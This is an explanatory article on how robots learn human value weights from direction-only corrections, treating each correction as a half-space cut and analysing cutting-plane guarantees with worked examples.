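# How much an AI can learn about human values from direction-only corrections

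## Direction-only corrections and the set of values they leave possible

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their feedback instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. Feedback can be as detailed as a recording of the whole task, but a direction-only correction contains very little information. An overseer, meaning whoever watches and judges the system, indicates which way its behavior should change but not how far. Examples include saying "slower" and tapping an arrow key to nudge a robot arm to the left.

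A single direction-only correction carries little information, but it rules out some accounts of what the overseer wants. A learner that keeps track of the remaining accounts can narrow them down with each correction. Cutting-plane theory, a branch of mathematical optimization, describes how quickly this happens.

### Values as weights

A value model is a formula that scores behavior. The simplest kind, and the one that nearly all the work on corrections uses, is a weighted sum. The designer lists some features, which are measurable properties of behavior such as speed or distance from people. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

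cost = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + … and so on for all d features.

Lower cost means better behavior. We write θ for the d weights together and θ* for the overseer's true weights, which the overseer need not know explicitly. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) is the central work on this kind of feedback. It assumes a person who can neither write the weights down nor demonstrate the ideal behavior, but who can tell whether the robot is acting correctly.

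The learner guesses θ and plans the behavior with the lowest cost under that guess. The overseer watches the behavior and corrects it. The learner then uses the correction to choose a new guess and plans again. This repeats until the overseer has nothing left to correct.

An example with two weights shows what a correction does. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup past a seated person and arrive on time. The model penalizes speed and closeness to the person, and each penalty has a weight. (In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues gave people tasks much like this one in 2017, each with velocity and one other feature.) If both weights lie between 0 and 10, every possible pair is a point in a square, with the speed weight along the bottom and the closeness weight up the side.

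The learner starts in the middle of the square, with both weights at 5. It plans the best path under those weights, so no small change would improve it. Swinging a little wider would lengthen the route and make the arm move faster, and the extra speed penalty would cancel the gain in distance. The overseer pushes the arm away from the person anyway. If that push was right, distance matters more to this overseer than the learner guessed, and the true closeness weight must be larger than the true speed weight. This rules out every point below the diagonal, which is half of the square.

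The learner takes a new guess from the middle of the remaining triangle, about 3.3 for speed and 6.7 for closeness, and the arm now swings wide. This time the overseer nudges it back toward the person. The guess had closeness weighing twice as much as speed, so the true ratio must be below two. That removes half of the triangle. After two nudges, and without a single number from the overseer, the learner can conclude that closeness matters between one and two times as much as speed. (It can conclude nothing about the overall size of the weights, since doubling both would leave the arm's path unchanged. In the robot tasks of Jin and colleagues, a separate cost for missing the goal, with a preset weight, pins down the scale.)

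### The hypothesis set

The hypothesis set contains all the value weights still consistent with the overseer's corrections so far. It starts as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and the designer must make the box large enough to contain θ*.

Each correction in the example kept only the weights on one side of a straight line. With three weights the boundary would be a plane, and with more, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. The region on one side of such a boundary is called a half-space. For weighted-sum models, Jin and colleagues prove that every valid direction-only correction confines θ* to a half-space whose boundary runs through the learner's current guess.

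The size of the hypothesis set is its volume, which means length for one weight, area for two, ordinary volume for three, and the corresponding quantity beyond that. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it; a disc is convex, but a crescent is not. Boxes and half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets, so the hypothesis set remains a single piece with no dents or holes however many corrections arrive. Because of this shape, a guess near the middle of the set ensures that the next boundary cuts off a substantial part of it.

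With one weight, this reduces to a guessing game, which Boyd works through in the lecture slides *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*. The learner guesses the midpoint of an interval, and each answer of "higher" or "lower" halves the interval, providing exactly one bit of information. Ten answers shrink an interval of length 10 to less than 0.01. With several weights, the middle of the set can be defined in many reasonable ways, and a cut through one of these middles may leave more than half of the set. The remaining set still represents the learner's uncertainty, and a Stanford University lecture on the same method calls it the "updated ignorance set".

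### What the overseer has to supply

Direction-only corrections compete with at least three other signals, which ask for different things from the person.

| Signal | What the overseer supplies | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete example of good behavior | Guides the arm along the whole route |
| Comparison | A choice between two behaviors on show | Picks the wide route over the narrow one |
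| Correction with a magnitude | A change of definite size to the current behavior | Moves the arm 8 cm farther out |
| Direction-only correction | A way to change the current behavior | Pushes outward, with any force |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for optimal behavior that does not depend on anything the learner has done, whereas a correction starts from an imperfect behavior and improves on it. Improving on what the robot did is much easier than demonstrating when the robot has many joints, because a demonstrator would have to get all of them right at every moment in a single attempt. Zhang and Dragan (2019), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, note that full demonstrations are often difficult or impossible for users to give. They add that a correction changes only one point along the way, so the robot has to extrapolate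 from it to the rest of the motion the person had in mind. The direction-only method avoids this step because it never reconstructs an intended motion.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare how much several types of feedback narrow the set of possible weights. If the overseer never errs, each piece of feedback amounts to one or more half-spaces in the space of weights, because it implies that one behavior scores at least as well as another. In a small grid world with two features, they allowed five pieces of feedback of each type and examined the set of weights that remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest set, since a single demonstration implies that the shown behavior scores at least as well as many alternatives. Comparisons and corrections yield one half-space each and left larger sets. With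 unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Comparisons can rank any two behaviors, including bad ones, while a correction only relates behaviors that begin from the same starting point.

The corrections in that study were complete improved behaviors, so its ranking does not directly apply to direction-only corrections. The geometry still applies, because a direction-only correction is the limit of an ordinary correction as the change becomes very small, and it also yields one half-space. Each direction-only correction should therefore provide far less information than a good demonstration. The argument for using them has to depend on how easily people can give them and how often they get them right.

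### Why magnitude is hard to give

In many correction methods, the size of the push matters. Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot bend its planned path in proportion to the force a person applied, then adjust the weights it gave to features of the path according to how much those features had changed. A harder push bends the path more and usually shifts the weights more. This works as long as the new path is better than the original.

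Jin and colleagues argue that this condition gets harder to meet as learning succeeds. Suppose the robot's commands are a point on a plane, and the cost grows with the distance from that point to the ideal commands. A correction of definite size is then valid only if it lands inside the circle that is centered on the ideal and passes through the robot's current position. When the robot is 10 cm off, a push straight at the ideal helps if it is shorter than 20 cm. When the robot is 1 cm off, a 3 cm push in the same direction leaves it 2 cm off on the other side. Between those two distances, the area of the circle shrinks a hundredfold. With four commands instead of two, as on a drone with four rotors, the target region would shrink ten-thousandfold.

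The share of directions that are valid, by contrast, stays the same as the robot approaches the ideal. A direction is valid if a small enough step along it lowers the true cost. On the plane, this includes every direction within 90 degrees of the straight line to the ideal, which is half of all directions whether the robot is 10 cm or 1 cm away. With any number of commands and other smooth cost functions, valid directions still fill half of the input space (the space of all changes to the robot's commands) wherever the robot is, until it reaches behavior that no small change can improve.

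A simulation by Jin and colleagues shows the failure that the argument predicts. They taught a pendulum to swing upright, with a program giving corrections in place of the overseer, and compared their direction-only learner with one that also uses magnitude. With corrections of size 0.00125, the magnitude-based learner did well for about 30 rounds, then got sharply worse as it neared the goal. At size 0.001 this decline disappeared, and at 0.0008 learning was stable but slow. The direction-only learner recovered the true weights at all three sizes. The comparison slightly disadvantages the magnitude-based learner, because the program kept its corrections the same size throughout, while a person might well make smaller ones as the robot improves. Still, a small increase in correction size was enough to make learning fail, and a person would have had no obvious way to know which sizes were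 safe.

There are two points against using only the direction of a correction. First, the learner discards useful information when the magnitude is correct. The current behavior is the best one under the learner's guess, so if a specific alternative turns out to be better, the guess is wrong by some margin. A learner that trusted the overseer could then rule out both the guess and weights near it, while direction alone puts the boundary exactly through the guess. Second, "half of all directions" describes how much room for error the overseer has, not how often people err. When the behavior is already close to ideal, it may be hard to tell even which direction is better. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they give directions more reliably than magnitudes.

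### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind direction-only corrections dates back to 1965, when A. Yu. Levin in the Soviet Union and Donald Newman in the United States independently proposed searching a convex set by cutting it through its center of gravity, according to the Russian textbook *Convex optimization* (2021). The method needs very few cuts, but *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of optimization theory, classes it as unusable in practice because the center is too hard to compute. Arkadi Nemirovski and Naum Shor separately developed a workable substitute in the mid-1970s, according to Todd's *The ellipsoid method redux* (2023). Their ellipsoid method keeps track of a simple rounded shape that encloses the remaining set. It became famous in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan used it to prove that linear programming, a basic problem in planning and logistics, has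 an efficient solution. In robotics, controllers had traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance to absorb before returning to the plan. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. Jin and colleagues, whose finished paper appeared in 2022, combined this idea with the cutting methods by using each push to cut the set of possible objectives.

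### Few weights, and features with names

Most of the direct evidence still comes from robots that learn only a few weights. Bajcsy and colleagues used tasks with two features. Jin and colleagues used four weights for a pendulum, five for a robot arm and seven for a drone. In each case the designers chose the features beforehand, and the learner only had to learn how much each one mattered. "Values" here therefore mainly means the weights on those features.

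Even within that limit, a correction does not single out one feature. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these effects could have been the person's aim. When they placed a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of the models they tested could learn from the robot's movements alone that only the laptop mattered. One model came close to the right answer after the researchers held the robot's motion constant and moved the laptop. Each correction narrows the hypothesis set by constraining a combination of feature weights, and separating those weights takes corrections that change the features in different proportions.

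The named features can also be very different from what the person has in mind. In the drone task of Jin and colleagues, people had to steer the drone through a gate that its value model did not represent. The model's seven weights applied to the drone's position and the thrust of its rotors, and none represented avoiding collisions. People taught the drone a route through the gate by adjusting those weights.

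## How one correction rules out part of the hypothesis set

A person corrects a robot's movements, but the hypothesis set contains weights, so the learner needs a rule that turns a direction of movement into a boundary among weights. Jin and colleagues derive this rule from one assumption about the person.

### From a push to an inequality

The learner first writes the correction in the same terms as the robot's plan. The plan, u, is a list of commands, such as the torque on each joint at each moment. The correction, a, is a list of the same length, with zeros everywhere except at the moment when the person intervened. In a keyboard game that Jin and colleagues built, the up arrow stood for a counterclockwise torque on the arm's first joint. When a person pushes the robot's hand instead, a standard formula converts the force into joint torques. Corrections to positions would be riskier because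 some robots cannot follow them directly. Most drones, for example, have to tilt before they can move sideways.

Next comes the assumption about the person. Write J(u, θ) for the cost of plan u under weights θ. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the cost rises as each command increases, so −∇J points in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The inner product of two lists, written with angle brackets, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The assumption is

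⟨−∇J(u, θ*), a⟩ > 0.

This is the earlier definition of a valid direction, written as a formula. If the overseer makes several corrections to the same plan, the learner averages them, and only the average has to meet the condition.

The learner does not know θ*, but θ* enters the condition in a simple way. The cost is a weighted sum of features, each totaled over the whole motion, plus a final cost with a preset weight. Its rate of change along a is therefore the same weighted sum of the features' rates of change. Let h₁ be the rate at which the total of feature 1 changes along the correction, h₂ the rate for feature 2, and so on, and let b be the rate for the preset final cost. The assumption then becomes

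h₁θ*₁ + h₂θ*₂ + … + b < 0,

or ⟨h, θ*⟩ + b < 0 for short. The learner can calculate h and b, because they depend only on its own plan, the features and the correction. It then discards every θ that violates the inequality, since the correction would not have been an improvement under those weights. The weights that satisfy it form a half-space.

The force of the push is irrelevant, because a push ten times as strong multiplies both h and b in the inequality by ten, which leaves the half-space unchanged.

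### What the robot's dynamics add

Calculating h requires accounting for a command's effects long after the robot carries it out. Extra torque now changes the arm's position a moment later, which changes every position after that. Each entry of h therefore has a direct part, for features that depend on the command itself, and an indirect part, for the command's effect on features through all the later states.

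Jin and colleagues find the indirect part by replacing the equations of motion near the planned path with straight-line approximations and chaining these together from each moment to the next. This gives a matrix that converts any small change in the commands into changes in the feature totals. They took the matrix from *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018), which inferred weights from a fragment of an optimal motion and needed an extra unknown for whatever happened after the fragment ended. Corrections don't require this unknown, because the robot planned the motion to its end and the final cost there is known. The matrix can also be built up one time step at a time, so the learner doesn't have to invert a very large matrix after every correction.

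### Why the boundary runs through the current guess

The boundary of the half-space consists of the weights for which ⟨h, θ⟩ + b is zero. The learner's current guess, θₖ, always lies on this boundary. The robot chose its plan to minimize the cost under θₖ, so the gradient ∇J(u, θₖ) is zero at that plan. Since ⟨h, θₖ⟩ + b is the inner product of this gradient with the overseer's correction, it is zero for any correction.

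The boundary passes through the learner's guess, so every direction-only correction is a central cut, which Boyd calls a neutral cut. The correction sets the boundary's angle, and a different correction to the same plan would rotate the boundary around the guess. The learner cannot control this angle, so it guesses near the middle of the set.

The cut is valid if it keeps θ*, which only requires the overseer to push in a direction that improves the plan. The cut is central if it passes through the guess, which requires the plan to have zero gradient under the guess. If the planning software stops before it reaches a minimum, some gradient remains and the cut misses the guess. A valid correction still keeps θ* in that case, but the cut may remove less of the hypothesis set than the theory guarantees.

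The overseer can steer toward a local minimum of the cost rather than the global one, because the gradient is zero at both. If the cost has several local minima, the overseer must keep steering toward the same one. An overseer who pushes the robot to pass an obstacle on the left in one round and on the right in the next can produce inequalities that no single set of weights satisfies.

Limits on the commands also affect how much a correction rules out. Jin and colleagues let the planner choose any commands that satisfy the equations of motion. Suppose instead that a motor is already at full torque and that, under the current guess, more torque would lower the cost. The gradient is then not zero. If the overseer asks for less torque, the guess violates the inequality, and the learner discards it along with the weights around it. This deep cut removes more than a central cut at the same angle.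 If the overseer asks for more torque, the guess satisfies the inequality and stays in the set. This shallow cut may remove very little.

Gusts of wind and imprecise motors don't affect the calculation. The learner evaluates h and b on the path it planned, not the one the robot followed, so the gradient under the guess is still zero.

### Why one term needs a fixed weight

If the learner had to infer the weight of every term in the cost, b would be zero. Each inequality would then be ⟨h, θ⟩ < 0, which does not determine the overall size of the weights, as in the first version of the cup example. All the boundaries would pass through the point where every weight is zero, and the hypothesis set would narrow to a thin wedge around the right proportions but never shrink to a point.

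Fixing the weight of one term solves this, because the corrections then compare the unknown weights with a known one. The designer has to choose a term that the overseer certainly cares about, because if its true weight were zero, no finite values of the other weights could represent the overseer's priorities.

### Two corrections worked through

The cup example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the arm carries the cup past the seated person in two steps, and only sideways movement matters. In step 1 the cup moves u₁ centimeters outward from the direct line to its destination, which brings it level with the person. In step 2 it moves a further u₂ centimeters, where a negative number means back toward the line. The cost is

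θ₁ × (u₁² + u₂²) + θ₂ × (10 − u₁)² + 5 × (u₁ + u₂)².

The first feature penalizes speed. The second penalizes closeness, measured as the shortfall from a 10 cm swing. The last penalizes ending away from the line, and its weight is fixed at 5. The first two weights can again each take any value from 0 to 10.

The learner's first guess is 5 for both weights. The cheapest plan under that guess moves the cup out 4 cm and back 2 cm, so it ends 2 cm from the line. During step 1 the overseer pushes the cup outward, which makes the correction a = (1, 0). Each term in the cost changes at a definite rate along this push:

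| Term | Weight | Rate of change along the push | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | θ₁ | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8θ₁ |
| Closeness | θ₂ | −2 × 6 = −12 | −12θ₂ |
| Ending off the line | 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 20 |

If the push was an improvement, the contributions must add up to less than zero:

8θ₁ − 12θ₂ + 20 < 0.

At the guess, the sum is 40 − 60 + 20 = 0, so the guess lies on the boundary. The boundary is a line that crosses the square from a height of about 1.7 on the left to about 8.3 on the right, passing through the center. The learner keeps the half of the square above the line.

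The 20 in this inequality comes entirely from the dynamics. The overseer's push during step 1 also carries the cup farther from the line at the end of step 2. Without this effect, the calculation would give 8θ₁ − 12θ₂ < 0. The guess satisfies that inequality, so the learner would keep the weights that produced the wrong behavior.

Let the next guess be 5 for speed and 7.5 for closeness. (The method of Jin and colleagues would choose about 4.2 and 7.2, the center of the largest ellipse that fits in the remaining region, but round numbers are easier to follow.) The new plan moves the cup out 5 cm and back 2.5 cm. This time the overseer leaves step 1 alone and nudges the cup toward the line during step 2, so a = (0, −1). The faster return raises the speed feature at a rate of 5, leaves closeness unchanged and lowers the fixed term's contribution at a rate of 25. The inequality is

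5θ₁ − 25 < 0,

so the speed weight must be below 5. The boundary is a vertical line through the new guess, and it removes a third of the remaining region. After two corrections, a third of the original square is left. An overseer with true weights of 2 for speed and 8 for closeness could have made both corrections, since those weights satisfy both inequalities. That overseer's ideal plan would move the cup out 7 cm and back 5 cm.

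The nudge in step 2 set a numerical bound on the speed weight because it traded speed against the fixed term. A correction that leaves the end point unchanged cannot do this. If the overseer had answered the first plan by pushing outward in step 1 and equally far inward in step 2, the fixed term would have dropped out, leaving 12θ₁ − 12θ₂ < 0. The AI would then have learned only that closeness matters more than speed, which is the diagonal cut from the earlier version of the example.

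### Corrections that teach a safety limit

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to corrections that people make to keep a robot out of danger. The robot is given its task objective, and the unknown weights define which behavior is unsafe. A weighted sum of features, g, is negative for safe behavior, so −g measures the safety margin. One feature has a fixed weight of 1, which again sets the scale.

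The robot minimizes the task cost plus a penalty, −γ ln(−g), where γ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, which keeps the plan on the safe side. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction does not raise this combined cost under the overseer's weights:

(rate of change of task cost) + γ × (rate of change of g) ÷ (−g) ≤ 0.

Dividing by the margin makes safety count for more as the robot nears the limit, but it also makes the inequality nonlinear in θ. Multiplying through by the margin gives a half-space. This is valid only if the margin is positive, meaning that the behavior was still safe by the overseer's own standard when the overseer intervened. That requirement, g < 0, is also linear in θ, so it gives a second half-space.

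Both the direction of a correction and the situation in which it comes rule out hypotheses. In a pendulum simulation by Xie and colleagues, the true rule was that 0.6 × angle + 1 × angular velocity must stay below 3, and the learner had to find the two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose the overseer steps in when the predicted angle is 1 and the predicted velocity is 2.2. If that state is still safe, then θ₁ + 2.2θ₂ < 3, whichever way the overseer pushed. This rules out weights of 1 and 1, which would give 3.2.

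The boundary from the direction passes through the guess, for the same reason as before. The boundary from the situation does not, because the robot's plan was strictly safe under the guess. The situation boundary can rule out more weights, but never the guess itself, and sometimes it rules out nothing.

The method also assumes that people correct the robot before it has gone too far. Xie and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that correcting a car after a crash is useless, and they give the overseer an emergency stop for when the robot has already gone too far. A stop restarts the robot and rules out no hypotheses. But someone who corrects the robot when they should have stopped it causes the learner to discard their true weights, as a push in the wrong direction can. Correcting early is less of a problem. When the researchers varied how close a simulated pendulum had to be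 to its limit before a correction could arrive, the learner found the right weights at every setting.

The experiments also tested a rival method that inferred more than a half-space from each correction. It treated the correction as the exact downhill gradient, including its size, and adjusted the weights to match. Over 50 runs on the pendulum, it needed about 240 corrections on average, compared with 12 for the half-space cuts. The test put the rival method at a disadvantage because the simulated corrections contained only a plus or minus sign and their size meant nothing, but a correction from an arrow key has the same limitation.

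### Comparisons cut too, but not necessarily through the guess

A choice between two complete behaviors also yields a half-space. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, derive the cut from the difference between the two behaviors' scores. For a weighted-sum model this difference is linear in θ, so the boundary is flat, though with a neural network it generally curves. The boundary consists of the weights that score both behaviors equally, and the current guess usually isn't one of them.

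In the cup example, suppose the learner shows the overseer its first plan, out 4 cm and back 2 cm, next to a wider one, out 7 cm and back 5 cm. Both end 2 cm from the line, so the fixed term cancels. If the overseer prefers the wider plan, then 54θ₁ − 27θ₂ < 0, so closeness must matter more than twice as much as speed. This removes three quarters of the square, including the guess. If the overseer prefers the first plan, this removes only the other quarter and keeps the guess. A direction-only correction to the first plan would have removed half of the square whatever its direction, because every line through the center divides the square in half.

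As the two behaviors become more alike, a comparison turns into a direction-only correction. Suppose the overseer compares the first plan with an otherwise identical one that swings out 1 cm farther in step 1. Preferring the wider plan gives 9θ₁ − 11θ₂ + 25 < 0, which removes about 64% of the square. With a difference of 1 mm, the inequality (multiplied by ten) is 8.1θ₁ − 11.9θ₂ + 20.5 < 0, almost identical to the one from the push. A learner that ignores the size of a valid 1 cm correction therefore removes 50% of the square instead of 64%.

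A comparison isn't automatically tied to the learner's guess, so its usefulness depends on which behaviors the learner shows. If all the remaining weights rank a pair the same way, a truthful answer removes nothing. Xie and colleagues therefore ask only about pairs that some of the remaining weights rank one way and others rank the other way. Either answer then removes part of the set, though possibly a small part.

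## How much of the set each correction removes

The learner's guess determines where the cut falls, since the overseer's correction sets only the angle. The learner has to guess before it sees the correction, so it needs a guess where a cut at any angle would remove a reasonably large share of the set.

### Why the guess belongs near the middle

In the worked cup example, how much the second correction removes depends on the learner's guess. This correction, the nudge in step 2, rules out every speed weight above the guess. With a guess of 5 for speed, it left 67% of the trapezoid that remained after the first push. If the learner had guessed 9 for both weights, the same nudge would have left 96%.

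If the true speed weight were above 9, the overseer could nudge the cup the other way, and the learner would discard 96% of the set. But if every point in the trapezoid is equally likely to be the true one, the speed weight is above 9 only 4% of the time. On average, a guess of 9 leaves 92% of the set, while a guess that splits the set evenly leaves 50%.

The learner doesn't know which angle the boundary will take, so the useful measure of a guess is its worst case, the smallest share of the set that a boundary through that point could remove. At the edge of a convex set that share is zero, because the boundary can run along the edge. The share grows as the guess moves inward.

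As with the square, any cut through the center of a box or an ellipsoid removes exactly half, because each point on one side has a mirror image on the other. A learner that starts at the center of its initial box is therefore guaranteed to remove half of it with the first correction. After that, the guaranteed share is usually smaller. Only sets with this kind of symmetry contain a point that guarantees exact halving (a result first established by the physicist Freeman Dyson), and a single slanted cut through a box destroys the symmetry.

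### What the center of gravity guarantees

For sets without that symmetry, the best general guarantee comes from the center of gravity. Grunbaum (1960), in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes*, proved that any flat cut through the center of gravity of a convex set leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume on each side, where d is the number of weights. This minimum share is 50% for one weight, about 44% for two and about 41% for four. It keeps falling as d grows but never drops below 1/e, about 36.8%. A correction that cuts through the center of gravity therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) of the hypothesis set, however many weights there are.

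The proof shows that a cone is the worst case:

1. Take any cut through the center of gravity and look at one side of it. Slice the whole set parallel to the cut, and replace each slice with a round one of the same volume, all centered on one axis. The new shape is still convex, each side keeps its volume, and the center of gravity stays on the cut.
2. Replace the chosen side with a cone that has the same base and the same volume. The cone tapers steadily to a tip, so it reaches at least as far from the cut as the old shape did. Then extend the cone past the cut until the extension holds as much volume as the other side. The extension widens at least as fast as the old shape, so it holds that volume closer to the cut.
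3. Both replacements shift the center of gravity toward the tip, or leave it where it was. A parallel cut through the cone's own center of gravity therefore separates off a tip no larger than the chosen side.
4. A cone's center of gravity lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. The separated tip is a copy of the whole cone at that scale, so it holds (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume. The chosen side holds at least as much.

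In the first version of the cup example, the learner's guess was the triangle's center of gravity. The second nudge halved the triangle only because the boundary happened to run through a corner. A vertical boundary would have divided it 5/9 to 4/9, the most uneven split the theorem allows for two weights.

No other rule for choosing a point has a better guarantee across all convex sets than choosing the center of gravity, because triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, called simplexes, have no point with a better guarantee. By Grunbaum's argument, every other convex set has a point with a better guarantee, although that point need not be the center of gravity.

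The theorem depends on convexity. For an arbitrary distribution of mass, Grunbaum proves only that some point has at least 1/(d + 1) of the mass on each side of any cut through it. With four weights, that is 20% instead of 41%, and it falls toward zero as the number of weights grows. A learner gets only this weaker guarantee if its hypothesis set has dents or separate pieces, or if it considers some of the remaining weights much more likely than others.

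### Even an ideal overseer has a limit

A cut through the center of gravity leaves at most 63.2% of the set and at least 36.8%, because the theorem applies to both sides of the cut. Lecture slides such as Boyd's give only the upper limit. Even an overseer who knew θ* exactly and picked each correction to teach as much as possible could not shrink the set by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) at a time.

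Measured in bits, where one bit means halving the volume, a correction through the center of gravity provides between 0.66 and 1.44 bits. The best choice of directions can therefore reduce the number of corrections needed to reach a given volume by at most a factor of about 2.2 compared with the worst valid choice. This limits how much overseers lose by not knowing how the learner works, but it also means that even a well-chosen correction will not settle most of the question at once.

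For some hypothesis sets, the overseer can repeatedly remove the largest share that a correction can remove. Suppose the set is a simplex and θ* lies close to one of its corners. A cut parallel to the face opposite that corner, keeping the corner, leaves a smaller simplex of the same shape, so the overseer can make the same kind of cut again. With four weights, each such correction leaves 41% of the current set.

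The ceiling comes from guessing in the middle of the set. In the cup example, the off-center guess of 9 could have eliminated 96% of the set with one lucky correction. A central guess rules out such a large reduction, but it also avoids the risk that a correction eliminates very little.

### Finding the center of gravity

With two weights, the set is a polygon, and a short formula gives its center of gravity. No one knows a fast way to compute the center exactly when there are many weights. Rademacher (2007), in *Approximating the Centroid is Hard*, proved that this problem is #P-hard for a set defined by half-spaces, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions.

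The proof uses the fact that when a cut divides a set into two pieces, the center of gravity of the whole set lies on the line between the centers of the pieces, closer to that of the larger piece. Its distances from those two centers give the fraction of the volume in each piece. Someone who could compute centers of gravity quickly could therefore start with the volume of a cube, add one inequality at a time, and multiply by the fraction kept at each step to get the volume of the final set. Earlier work had shown that computing this volume is #P-hard, even if every inequality only requires one coordinate to be no greater than another.

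Approximating the center of gravity takes much less computation than finding it exactly. In 2004, Bertsimas and Vempala showed how to solve convex problems by estimating the center from random points. Their algorithm starts at a point in the set and takes random steps within it until its position is nearly independent of where it began. Repeating this gives a sample of points whose average is close to the center of gravity. The learner only needs to check whether a point is in the set, which it can do by testing the point against each correction so far. The number of sample points needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

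A small error in locating the center has little effect on how much a correction is guaranteed to remove. If the boundary misses the true center by a distance t, measured in units of the set's smallest standard deviation, each side still holds at least 1/e − t of the volume. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the maximum share that can remain from 63.2% to 73.2%. The average of 100 independent random points from the set is typically off by about that much in any one direction. Rademacher also proved that an efficient algorithm needs randomness to get reliably within a hundredth of that standard deviation if it can only test whether points are in the set.

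### The largest ellipsoid that fits inside

Jin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using the center of the maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid as their guess. Finding that center is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can solve it reliably.

The software describes an ellipsoid as a ball of radius 1 that has been stretched by a matrix B and moved to a center c. Each earlier correction requires ⟨h, θ⟩ + b < 0, and the whole ellipsoid satisfies this (up to its edge) when

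‖Bh‖ + ⟨h, c⟩ + b ≤ 0.

Here ‖Bh‖ is how much the ellipsoid's extent adds to ⟨h, c⟩ at its point nearest the boundary. Each correction and each side of the initial box gives one such condition. The software looks for the B and c that define the ellipsoid of largest volume that meets every condition.

The amount of computation grows with the number of conditions, m. *Improved complexity for maximum volume inscribed ellipsoids* (2001) gives a method that takes on the order of m³·⁵ operations, times a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy and the shape of the set. With four weights and 45 corrections, m is 53 and m³·⁵ is about a million, which is trivial for a modern computer. The learner can also drop any condition that later corrections have made redundant. Boyd recommends the inscribed-ellipsoid method when each new cut takes a lot of effort to obtain, as it does here, because a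 person has to watch the robot and intervene for every one.

The guarantee is less straightforward. Jin and colleagues use the result that at most 1 − 1/d of the hypothesis set remains after each correction, and Boyd's slides give the same figure. It cannot be right for every set. For one weight it would mean that nothing remains, when the real figure is one half. For two weights it would mean that at most half remains. But in the cup trapezoid, the center of the largest inscribed ellipse has a speed weight of 4.2, and the nudge in step 2 would leave 58% of the set. (The center of gravity, at 3.9, would leave 55%.)

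A different guarantee holds for any number of weights, but it applies to the ellipsoid's volume instead of the set's. Each cut through the ellipsoid's center reduces the volume of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set to at most 84.4% of its previous value. Enlarging that ellipsoid by a factor of d about its center makes it contain the whole hypothesis set, so the set's volume must also shrink in the long run. Tarasov, Khachiyan and Erlikh introduced the approach in *The method of inscribed ellipsoids* (1988), which describes its number of steps as optimal in order of magnitude.

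### An ellipsoid around the outside

In the older ellipsoid method, the learner guesses the center of an ellipsoid that encloses the hypothesis set. A correction cuts this ellipsoid in half, and the learner then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

The new ellipsoid is d/(d + 1) times as wide as the old one in the direction of the cut and d/√(d² − 1) times as wide in every other direction. With four weights (d = 4), it shrinks to 80% of its old width in one direction and grows by 3.3% in the other three, so its volume falls to 88.1% of what it was. Standard lecture notes give a slightly looser upper limit that is easier to work with, e^(−1/(2(d + 1))) of the previous volume, or 90.5% with four weights.

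*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) applies this volume limit to learning a person's values. The learner carries out a series of tasks for someone, who demonstrates the right behavior whenever the learner's choice is bad enough to surprise them. The demonstration is better than the learner's choice under the person's true weights but not under the learner's guess, so it rules out a half-space that may extend past the guess. Amin and colleagues shift the boundary back so that it runs exactly through the guess, which is the center of the ellipsoid. This rules out less than the demonstration allows, but it lets them use the volume limit after every surprise.

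This method is fast. The learner stores one center and one matrix, however many corrections it has received, and each update takes on the order of d² operations. But each new ellipsoid includes some weights that the overseer has already ruled out. Boyd notes in *Ellipsoid Method* that the ellipsoid can get longer even as its volume shrinks.

A new guess can fall among weights that an earlier correction ruled out. Suppose the initial ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1, and the true point is 0.05 to the right of its center. The first correction rules out the left half, and the next guess is 1/3 to the right of the original center. The second correction rules out everything to the right of that guess, and the third guess is at 1/9. If the third correction also points left, the fourth guess will be 1/27 to the left of the original center, in the half that the first correction ruled out. Asking the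 overseer about that guess would waste a correction. A learner that kept its old inequalities could notice this and reuse one of them to make another cut without a new correction.

### Analytic, volumetric and largest-ball centers

If the learner multiplies together a point's distances from each of the boundaries, the result is largest at the analytic center. A few steps of Newton's method, a standard way to solve smooth optimization problems, will usually find it. Boyd reports that the analytic center works well in practice. But it depends on how the learner describes the set, not just on the set's shape. If the overseer gives the same correction twice, the set stays the same but the analytic center moves away from that boundary. Jin and colleagues preferred the inscribed ellipsoid partly because the effect of an analytic-center cut on volume is harder to analyze.

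For any point in the set, the distances to the boundaries determine an ellipsoid around it that always fits inside the set. The volumetric center is the point where this ellipsoid is largest. According to a survey by Mitchell (2001), the number of cuts the volumetric method needs is of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical minimum. This bound covers the whole sequence of cuts, so a single correction is not guaranteed to remove any fixed share of the set.

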